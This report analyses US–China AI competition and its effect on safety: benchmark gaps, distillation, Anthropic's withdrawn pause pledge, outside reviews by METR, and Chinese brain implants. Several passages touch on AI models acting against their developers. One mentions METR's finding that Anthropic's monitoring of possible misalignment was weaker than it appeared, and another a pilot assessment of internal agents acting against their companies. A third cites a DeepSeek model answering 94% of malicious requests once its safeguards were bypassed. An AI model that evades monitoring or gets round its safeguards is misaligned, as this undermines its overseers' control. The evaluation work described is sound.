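Some headlines suggest that China has almost caught up. The best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart in Stanford's annual AI Index, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

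A 3% gap in scores can correspond to a larger gap in ability or time, because good and excellent models both score near the maximum on easy tests. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But on a difficult test of working at a computer's command line, GLM-5.3 solved 28.3% of the tasks and Claude solved 42.7%, as Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reports.

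Artificial Analysis later made its index harder. By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18 in about three months, partly because American models got stronger and partly because the tests changed. We therefore can't conclude that the American lead grew sixfold.

Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some private ones so that no developer could train for them. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a private programming test DeepSeek's model solved 44% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 78%. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a government agency, may have a political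 agenda, and notes that CAISI found a widening gap while Artificial Analysis found a fairly steady one. Choosing the tests in advance makes it harder to produce a convenient result, but CAISI still decided which skills to measure.

The same thing happened with Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot had published. It also took first place on a popular coding leaderboard. NDTV reports that Sacks cited the latest Chinese progress as a reason not to slow American AI with excessive regulation. That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When testers gave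 it 41 known flaws in a web browser's software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

By mid-September the Chinese model K3 had dropped from third to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). How close Chinese models look depends on whether the latest release was Chinese or American.

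### Computing power and adoption

The American advantage appears larger in computing power than in the tests. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. Nvidia's Rubin processor can do at least 17 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and has twice the memory, according to figures from Tom's Hardware.

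More computing power does not produce a proportionally better model, though. Epoch estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. On Epoch's index GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi 145, a smaller gap than the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot could also use methods that others had already tested. But a company also needs chips to serve its customers, run experiments and operate large numbers of AI agents, and a single model's score doesn't reflect these uses. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the chip shortage could matter much more than it has so far.

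China may have the advantage in adopting AI. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the country that uses AI most widely will benefit more than the one with the best model. They point out that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, and that 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. In surveys, 72% of Chinese people say they trust AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Klaassen and McDonald estimate that 40% of companies in the United States and Europe have built AI into their work.

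These figures can't be compared directly. Many factory robots do not use the kind of AI that American laboratories build, and Klaassen and McDonald give no Chinese figure to set beside the 40%. Still, the figures show why someone in Beijing might care little about a seven-month gap on difficult tests. A hospital can benefit from a cheap, slightly outdated model, though a few months may matter a great deal for military hacking or for building the next generation of AI.

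### Distillation and the limits of copying

Distillation helps Chinese laboratories stay close with fewer chips. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes much less computing power than finding good answers through trial and error.

On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of the most advanced American models. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of running 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, so a single account might not have looked unusual. According to KPBS, China's commerce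 ministry called the American claims groundless, pointed out that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

Both governments have a point. Distillation is a standard technique that companies often use to make smaller versions of their own models. The American complaint is mainly about distilling a competitor's model without permission. The ministry's reply doesn't address the fake accounts.

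A developer that only copies can't take the lead, because it needs a better model to copy. If collecting the answers takes a month, and training and testing take two more, its model will appear at least three months after the original. By then the leader may have released another one. Distillation can keep a follower close, but overtaking requires original work. Chinese laboratories do such work, as DeepSeek showed when it trained R1 on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI did pass Google by using Google's own research, the transformer design behind today's language models, which Google published in 2017. But distillation wouldn't have given OpenAI that design, because it reveals only how a finished model behaves.

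American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic said in October that it had strengthened its defenses against copying. If Chinese models fall further behind as a result, that will help show how much they depended on distillation. But the United States restricted Chinese access to rented chips at about the same time, and Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because of this, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

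Outsiders cannot distill a model that a company keeps to itself. If American laboratories use unreleased models to build better ones, Chinese laboratories will be unable to learn from those models through distillation just as progress speeds up. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the resulting lead would last, because returns to research usually diminish and shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly predicts that Chinese laboratories would soon follow an American superintelligence with their own, as the Soviet Union followed with the atomic bomb, unless the first superintelligence immediately gave its owner a decisive advantage.

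### Signs of a race to superintelligence

Ordinary rivals also want better models and more customers, so new releases and high scores tell us little about whether a country is racing to superintelligence. Other evidence would be more useful:

| | Ordinary industrial rivalry | Race to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Many companies use them for many purposes | The state gathers most of them in one or two projects |
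| Spending | Companies expect customers to pay it back | The state keeps paying for research that earns nothing |
| Strongest models | Companies sell them or publish the weights | Developers keep them secret and use them to improve AI |
| Researchers | They publish and travel freely | They stop publishing and need permission to travel |
| Safety | The usual rules apply | The state exempts its main projects |

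China mostly fits the middle column. Its chips remain spread among competing companies, and Moonshot published the weights of its strongest model in November. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the industry to remain unprofitable until perhaps 2030, but blames a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models, as one would expect when too many companies chase the same customers. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time because of the model's hacking ability, which a developer concerned only with speed would be unlikely to do.

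Some evidence suggests that China is racing. Reuters reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, although the aim may just have been to protect trade secrets. According to The Decoder, Chinese developers say, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, that their models already speed up their own research. American companies fit the right-hand column better in some respects, since several openly aim for superintelligence and keep their strongest models in-house for months. They don't fit it on funding, most of which comes from private investors.

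How China distributes its chips is probably the most informative sign of whether it is racing. China has too few advanced chips to run a giant secret project without taking them from its commercial laboratories, and outsiders would notice if several of those laboratories suddenly stopped releasing competitive models. They would still have to rule out export controls as the cause.

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But it could still start racing out of fear. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure on a large scale. Chen also wrote that hostile forces could use AI to threaten the country's political system. A government that believes this has a reason to want equally powerful AI,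 even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone.

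## Evidence on whether competition makes developers less careful

A company can feel pressure from a rival whether or not Beijing is aiming for superintelligence. Researchers have studied whether this pressure makes people careless, using an experiment and decades of records from one field of science. For AI companies and makers of brain implants, the evidence is mostly a few decisions and the reasons people gave for them.

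### An experiment with 338 players

In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment in which 338 people, recruited online, played a two-player race as companies developing a technology. In each round both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 if the rival chose safe development and 2 if the rival chose unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, which were split if the players tied.

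Players who had been unsafe and won or tied risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 90%, a winner who had been unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of losing everything.

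These rules imply the following average earnings for a player in a nine-round race, if the points from each round and the prize count equally:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe, against a safe rival | Always safe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, a player earns more by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, two players who trusted each other would both stay safe, because even a player who exploits a safe rival in every round earns less than if both stay safe. But a player who stays safe earns almost nothing if the rival is unsafe.

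Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people who disliked gambling to play more safely than others. But players chose the unsafe option about equally often at both risk levels, and their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

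The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was imitation. When players had just made a safe move and were level with their rival, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that they would make one in the next round. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just made safe moves, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that leaders took slightly more risks, if anything. These results give little reason to expect whoever is ahead to slow down.

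The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment. Every player also had a rival and the same prize to win, so we can't tell whether people would have been more careful alone. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Results from mathematical models conflict on whether such shared danger makes competitors more careful. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that rivals tend to copy each other's carelessness.

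### Hurried protein structures

A study of scientists comes closer to showing that competition itself lowers quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit.

A team can improve its protein structure by working on it for another month, but a rival may publish first. If the extra month would make the work 4% more valuable and losing the race would halve its value, the team should keep working as long as the chance of a rival publishing that month is below 8%. Important proteins attract more teams, which raises this chance, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush the most important projects and do them worst.

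To test this, they used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. They estimated each protein's scientific potential from what researchers knew about it beforehand, so that the quality of the finished work couldn't affect the estimate. They measured competition by counting the teams that deposited very similar structures at around the same time, and speed by the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. For quality, they used standard technical measures, such as how fine a detail the structure shows.

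Proteins with more potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished their structures faster and at lower quality. Taxpayers had already funded most of this work, and Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the poor structures up to standard would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

Important proteins may be harder to study, which would also explain the lower quality of work on them. Hill and Stein therefore looked separately at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among these scientists, a protein's potential was less strongly linked to haste, although the proteins were no easier for them to study. Clancy, who writes a newsletter about innovation research, concludes that competition doesn't have to produce worse work if scientists have different incentives.

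This is good evidence that people cut corners when they fear losing a race. The rivals were other laboratories in the same field, so the effect doesn't require an international contest. But a poor protein structure usually does little harm, and another team can redo it. Scientists might be more careful with work that could kill people, or they might neglect dangers that reviewers can't see even more than they neglect quality that reviewers can see.

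### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most direct example from AI is a promise that Anthropic withdrew. In September 2023 the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that commitment with public goals and conditional promises.

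Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests had proved ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cited a RAND report that judged protecting models from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

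Competition played a larger part in the policy itself. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was blunter with the press. Firstpost quotes the company as citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

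The new policy still includes promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their level of safety, and delay if necessary |
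| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that most worries theorists who study such races. A Chinese company could create that situation as easily as an American one, because the policy doesn't distinguish between them.

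Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention China. The only other developers it names are OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which it mentions because they adopted similar policies. China may still have mattered indirectly. Anthropic complained that policymakers had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and American politicians usually justify that choice by pointing to China. If fear of China kept Washington from adopting rules that would have bound Anthropic's American rivals, it also increased the disadvantage Anthropic would face by pausing alone.

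We can't tell how much competition influenced Anthropic's decision to change its policy. A company that wants to escape a burdensome promise has a reason to blame its rivals, and ambiguous tests would be a problem even without competition. But Anthropic said openly that it changed the policy partly because of what competitors might do, which is stronger evidence than most of what outsiders can observe.

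### Precautions that cost money

Amodei says Anthropic has also put safety ahead of profit at times. He listed steps that had lost the company business in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make any generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. In the meantime it offered them to selected partners for defense. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting.

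He also described Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them. Competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. In this case, customers create pressure to be less careful, although Anthropic says it has kept the filters strict.

Calvin's list included the dropped pledge, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and Anthropic's remark after the White House accord in September that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei defended the change of policy as necessary flexibility but accepted that the company could have handled some other matters better. He argued that a company has more influence on the industry's standards if it is at the frontier. That may be true, but the argument gives a company a safety reason to keep racing, whatever its other motives.

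### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. In its August 2026 report, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then reviewed this part of the report.

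In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was probably low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples that the public version left out, that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

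The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The findings are troubling because a safety case that depends on models being weak stops being valid as they improve, and Anthropic's were improving fast. In November METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. It studied the company from mid-August to late October, so the study was already under way when Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

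A separate November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risks of automating AI research. The reviewers agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Rivalry affected what METR could publish about this acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers". The secrecy may be justified, since publishing a faster way to build AI would speed up every developer, including Chinese laboratories. But it also prevents other scientists from checking METR's conclusions.

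Carelessness can have causes other than haste. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic ran contractors' chats without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. A company with no competitors could make the same mistake. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". According to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson thought new rules would achieve little unless companies also changed their culture. Competition may have helped create that culture, but Robinson's resignation is better evidence that insiders see a problem than of what caused it.

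### When rivals copy precautions

Developers may also copy each other's safety practices, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". After Anthropic adopted its first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, and other developers followed later. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) quotes the head of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates these policies, recalling in July 2025 that companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans". SaferAI found that Meta's policy had improved enough since October 2024 to overtake Google DeepMind's, but that every company's risk management was still weak.

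Companies copied one another even faster in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised access for outside evaluators and OpenAI matched the promise within a day. This suggests that competition doesn't always push standards down. Both companies wanted to look trustworthy to the public and the government, and neither wanted to be the only one that kept inspectors out.

Before the details of the promised access were settled, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In mid-October, six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its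 veto over METR's findings but kept a right to make narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. OpenAI had still only promised similar access at that time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess, but each company chooses its own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this could compromise their independence. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

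Competing companies can cooperate on inspections before anyone makes a public promise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI companies' internal agents would act against them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in February and March 2026, the same period in which Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

The difference may depend on how much each precaution slows a company down. Companies can write policies and admit inspectors without much delay, and Reuters reports that they present outside evaluation as a way to be safe at full speed. A pause, however, gives rivals time to catch up. Similarly, Anthropic's policy commits the company to trying to match a competitor's better safeguard when the burden is comparable, but not necessarily to delaying development. These few cases suggest, but don't prove, that competition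 spreads precautions that take little time and discourages slower ones, which is worrying if the most important precaution is to take more time.

### Chinese and American companies compared

If pressure from a rival makes companies careless, Chinese laboratories should be less careful than American ones, because they are behind and have less money. The published comparisons mostly fit this prediction. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI a D each. It failed both Chinese companies it graded, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Two months later CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

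These results are more than a year old, and the companies have released several generations of models since. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish about their safety work. Since 2023 Chinese law has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, so a Chinese company may run required tests that graders abroad don't count. Those assessments check closely for politically unwelcome content, but a model that passes may still help someone build a weapon.

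More recent evidence is mixed. ChinaTalk observed that Chinese laboratories seem to rush out their strongest models, but Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time. Users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are published, so waiting matters more for an open-weight model than for a chatbot that the company can still correct.

The American companies received very different grades even though they all faced the same Chinese competitors. The three with the strongest models received the highest grades, which fits the idea that companies cut corners when they are behind. But richer companies can also hire more safety researchers, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety. A company's character and resources probably matter as much as its position in the race.

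### Neuralink's animal tests

The best-known accusation of haste in brain implants concerns Elon Musk's company Neuralink. In December 2022 Reuters reported that current and former employees blamed pressure from Musk for botched animal experiments. The company had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, including more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. Many implant experiments require killing the animal afterward to examine its tissue, so the total alone doesn't show wrongdoing. But Reuters identified four experiments, on 86 pigs and two monkeys, that human errors had spoiled. In one, staff put devices of the wrong size into 25 of 60 pigs. Employees said the company had to repeat tests as a result and killed more animals than necessary.

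Musk had tried to make Neuralink staff work faster by telling them to imagine they had bombs strapped to their heads. In February 2022 he emailed them an article about Swiss researchers whose implant had helped a paralyzed man walk, and complained that Neuralink was moving too slowly.

Regulators later confirmed only part of this account. The US Department of Agriculture, which enforces the animal welfare law, inspected Neuralink in January 2023 and found no violations apart from a 2019 incident that the company had reported itself, in which a surgeon used an unapproved sealant on a monkey. The law doesn't limit how many animals a company may use, so a company can waste animals through haste without breaking it. In June 2023, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether implants may go into people, found poor record keeping and quality control at Neuralink's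 California animal laboratory, including missing calibration records for instruments. They found no such problems at its Texas site.

The FDA also slowed Neuralink down. It rejected the company's first application for a human trial in early 2022 over safety concerns, including the battery and the possibility that the implant's fine wires would move within the brain. It approved a trial in May 2023. Even if employees felt rushed, Neuralink couldn't put its device into a person without the agency's approval. No American regulator has had the same settled authority over the release of AI models.

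China seems to have had little to do with Neuralink's hurry. Musk was already impatient several years before China first approved an implantable BCI, and the rival he cited to his staff was a team in Switzerland.

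## The contest over brain implants

Neuralink was in a hurry before it had a Chinese rival. In March 2026, the Shanghai company Neuracle got ahead of it by winning approval to sell a brain implant called NEO for long-term use. No American maker of BCIs has yet received such approval. NEO is the best test so far of whether national rivalry brings useful implants to patients sooner, and whether it does so by lowering the standard of evidence.

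### China's plan for the industry

China's main policy on BCIs was issued in July 2025 by seven public bodies, including the industry ministry, the health commission and the National Medical Products Administration. The last of these signed a plan to promote the BCI industry while also deciding whether its medical devices may go on sale. By 2027 the seven bodies want Chinese electrodes, chips and complete devices to reach an advanced international level, and factories, hospitals and consumers to adopt BCIs faster, according to *Implementation Opinions of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. By 2030 they want two or three globally influential companies and a place at the forefront of global rankings.

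NSCEB staff credit this document with making BCIs a national "future industry", alongside quantum technology and 6G, but seven government departments had already named BCIs one of ten flagship products for future industries in January 2024, according to China Daily's *Brain computer interface gains traction in nation* (2025). A guest on the American radio program Science Friday said the latest five-year plan lists BCIs among six industries that matter most to the country's future competitiveness.

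China also prepared to pay for implants before any were on sale. About a year before NEO's approval, the national insurance agency issued pricing guidelines with three billing categories for BCIs, and several provinces put them into effect. Within 48 hours of the approval, the agency gave NEO a classification code, which a hospital needs before it can bill public insurance. These details come from *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*, an article by Paradromics, an American competitor of Neuralink.

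A code doesn't guarantee insurance coverage. Paradromics puts the cost of the procedure at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $41,000 to $69,000). The government-set fee for the surgery is about $900, and public insurance did not cover the device when the article appeared. IBTimes UK's *China Beats Elon Musk* reported in June that insurance coverage was in place, but the hospital that later implanted the first commercial NEO was still hoping for better payment arrangements in July.

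Private investors put more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) into Chinese BCI companies in 2025, up from 200 million yuan the year before, according to a report in a Chinese financial newspaper (傅, 2026, *脑机接口迎产业化落地窗口期*). The timing suggests that official support encouraged them, although clinical progress would also have attracted money.

### How NEO works

NEO's electrodes rest on the dura, outside the brain, although Reuters described them as going directly into the brain. The implant has eight contacts, each 3.2 millimeters across, on two short strips. Liu, Shan and colleagues describe the design and the first patient's results in *Reclaiming Hand Functions after Complete Spinal Cord Injury with Epidural Brain-Computer Interface*. Some of them work for Neuracle and others for Tsinghua University, where the device originated.

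Before the operation, doctors find the area that controls the hand by scanning the patient's brain while he tries to grasp. The surgeon opens a small window in the skull over that area, stitches the strips to the dura and replaces the bone. The surgeon then sets a coin-sized titanium case into a shallow groove in the skull. A coil held against the scalp by a magnet powers the implant and receives its signals through the skin, so the implant doesn't need a battery, which would run down, or a wire through the skin, which could let in infection.

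When the patient imagines grasping, a computer recognizes the pattern in his brain activity and inflates a glove that closes his hand. The glove opens his hand when he imagines letting go. Calibrating the decoder takes about ten minutes.

The first patient, a man in his fifties, had lost the use of both hands in a car accident more than ten years earlier. He received NEO in October 2023 and used it at home for nine months, eating and drinking with its help. Liu and colleagues scored the decoder on a scale that penalizes both missed grasps and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.8 after the first calibration and averaged 0.91 over the nine months, while guessing would have scored 0.09. The brain signals grew stronger over that time, whereas signals from electrodes inside the brain often fade.

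He also became able to hold objects without the device. Liu and colleagues suggest that the glove helped because it closed his hand at the moment he tried to move it, so that commands from the brain and sensations from the hand reached the damaged part of the spinal cord together. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one patient, who also did nine months of exercises.

### The trial behind the approval

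Neuracle began its main trial in May 2025. It planned to enroll 32 people who had been paralyzed by a neck injury for at least a year and had been stable for six months, according to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials. All of them would get the implant and know they had it. The main measure of success was how well each patient could grasp with NEO after three months, compared with their unaided grasp before surgery. Doctors would record harmful events for six months, and the company did not plan to share data on individual patients.

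In December the project reported that all 32 patients had met the goal, according to Pandaily's *100% Success Rate* (2025). Grasping scores rose by an average of 8 to 9 points on the Action Research Arm Test, which allots 18 of its 57 points to grasping. With the device off, patients' total scores for the arm and hand improved by 10.71 points. The project reported no device-related harm over a combined 4,951 days of use.

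That total averages only about 155 days per patient, or five months. Paradromics writes that the trial had 18 months of follow-up. This could be true only of the four people who received NEO in an earlier pilot study, because the main trial was less than ten months old when the regulator approved the device on March 13, 2026.

The approval covers adults aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp but still have some use of their upper arms. About 3.7 million people in China live with spinal cord injuries, according to *国产侵入式脑机接口获批上市，实现全球首发* (2026), a brokerage's research note, but only a fraction of them would qualify. The first patient to receive NEO by prescription had surgery at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai on July 13, four months after the approval, according to Fudan University's *World’s First* (2026).

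### The American field

American companies have more ambitious devices than Chinese companies do, but less permission to sell them. Paradromics summarized the field in spring 2026. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* includes Neuralink's own count of its participants.

| Device | Electrodes | People reported to have received it | Regulatory status |
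|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (Neuracle) | 8, outside the dura | 36 in trials, and the first commercial patient in July 2026 | Approved in China for long-term use |
| N1 (Neuralink) | 1,024, inside the brain | 21 by January 2026 | In trials, with no application for approval expected before 2027 |
| Stentrode (Synchron) | 16, in a blood vessel | 6 in its US trial | In early trials |
| Connexus (Paradromics) | 421, inside the brain | The first trial participant | In its first long-term trial |
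| Layer 7 (Precision Neuroscience) | 1,024, on the brain surface | 37, temporarily | Cleared in the US in April 2025 for short-term use |

Paradromics counts Precision's device as an approved American BCI, while NSCEB staff write that the United States has no commercially available implantable BCI. The accounts differ because the FDA has cleared Precision's device only for implants that stay in place for up to 30 days. The FDA grants this kind of clearance to devices that are similar enough to ones already on sale. A device that stays in for years usually needs premarket approval, for which the company must show from its own trials that the device is safe and effective.

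Researchers know most about the problems of electrodes inside the brain. In 2024 Neuralink disclosed that some threads had pulled back from the brain of its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, leaving him with fewer working electrodes. Scar tissue can also weaken the signal. BrainGate, an American university consortium, has tested such electrodes for about two decades, but *Interim safety profile from the feasibility study of the BrainGate* (2023) still started from the premise that their long-term safety in people was unknown.

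Synchron has reported better results for its blood-vessel implant. None of its six US participants had a serious device-related problem with the brain or blood vessels in a year, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. But a trial this small could easily miss blood clots, the main worry with this route. Paradromics has even less long-term evidence. Surgeons at the University of Michigan implanted the first device in its current trial, which is meant to collect preliminary safety information, according to Fromson's *University of Michigan implants first-in-human Paradromics wireless brain-computer interface*.

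### The commission staff's warning

NSCEB staff argued in September 2026 that the United States could lose its lead in BCIs through neglect. Six federal bodies fund or regulate the technology without shared milestones. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main government program for brain research, has fallen by about half in three years, and its legal authorization expires in 2027. Researchers are short of lab monkeys, which came mostly from China. FDA review of a new implant in the highest risk class can take 12 to 18 months, and Medicare would not cover the implant even after approval.

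They want shared databases, faster trials and a national office to coordinate biotechnology. To speed up trials, for example, one ethics board could review a trial for all the hospitals taking part. The FDA would also publish the common faults it finds in applications so companies could avoid them.

The complaint about research money is well founded, since the BRAIN Initiative helped fund Synchron's US trial and many laboratories depend on it. The complaint about slow review explains China's lead less well. No American company is known to have applied for premarket approval of a long-term BCI, so the length of that review can't have held them back. FDA rules may have delayed them earlier, when they sought permission to start human trials, as happened to Neuralink. NSCEB staff want the FDA to weigh risks more flexibly before it blocks early trials, while keeping its standards. That could remove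 pointless delays, but the FDA's check is meant to catch risks like the battery and wire problems that held up Neuralink's trial.

They write that new treatments for neurological conditions have only a 5.9% chance of FDA approval once human trials begin and take an average of 11.1 years to get there. Those figures come from a report on drugs for the central nervous system, not implants. Drugs and devices go through different trials and fail for different reasons. An Alzheimer's drug has to change the course of a disease that scientists only partly understand, while a BCI can help a patient without repairing the injury if it reads the patient's intention. The success rate for BCIs could be higher or lower, but the field is too young for anyone to calculate it.

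Lack of coverage is a more serious obstacle. Paradromics cites a study of 64 novel technologies that US regulators authorized between 2016 and 2019. Only 44% of them obtained any Medicare coverage. The company says a national coverage decision on a novel device takes about five years, whereas NSCEB staff put the usual gap between approval and national coverage at about one year. In April 2026 the FDA and Medicare announced a program called RAPID that could shorten the gap to two months by letting companies collect evidence for both agencies at once. NSCEB staff want the program to include BCIs explicitly. A change like this would help patients without weakening the evidence that an implant is safe.

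### Paradromics's reply to the headlines

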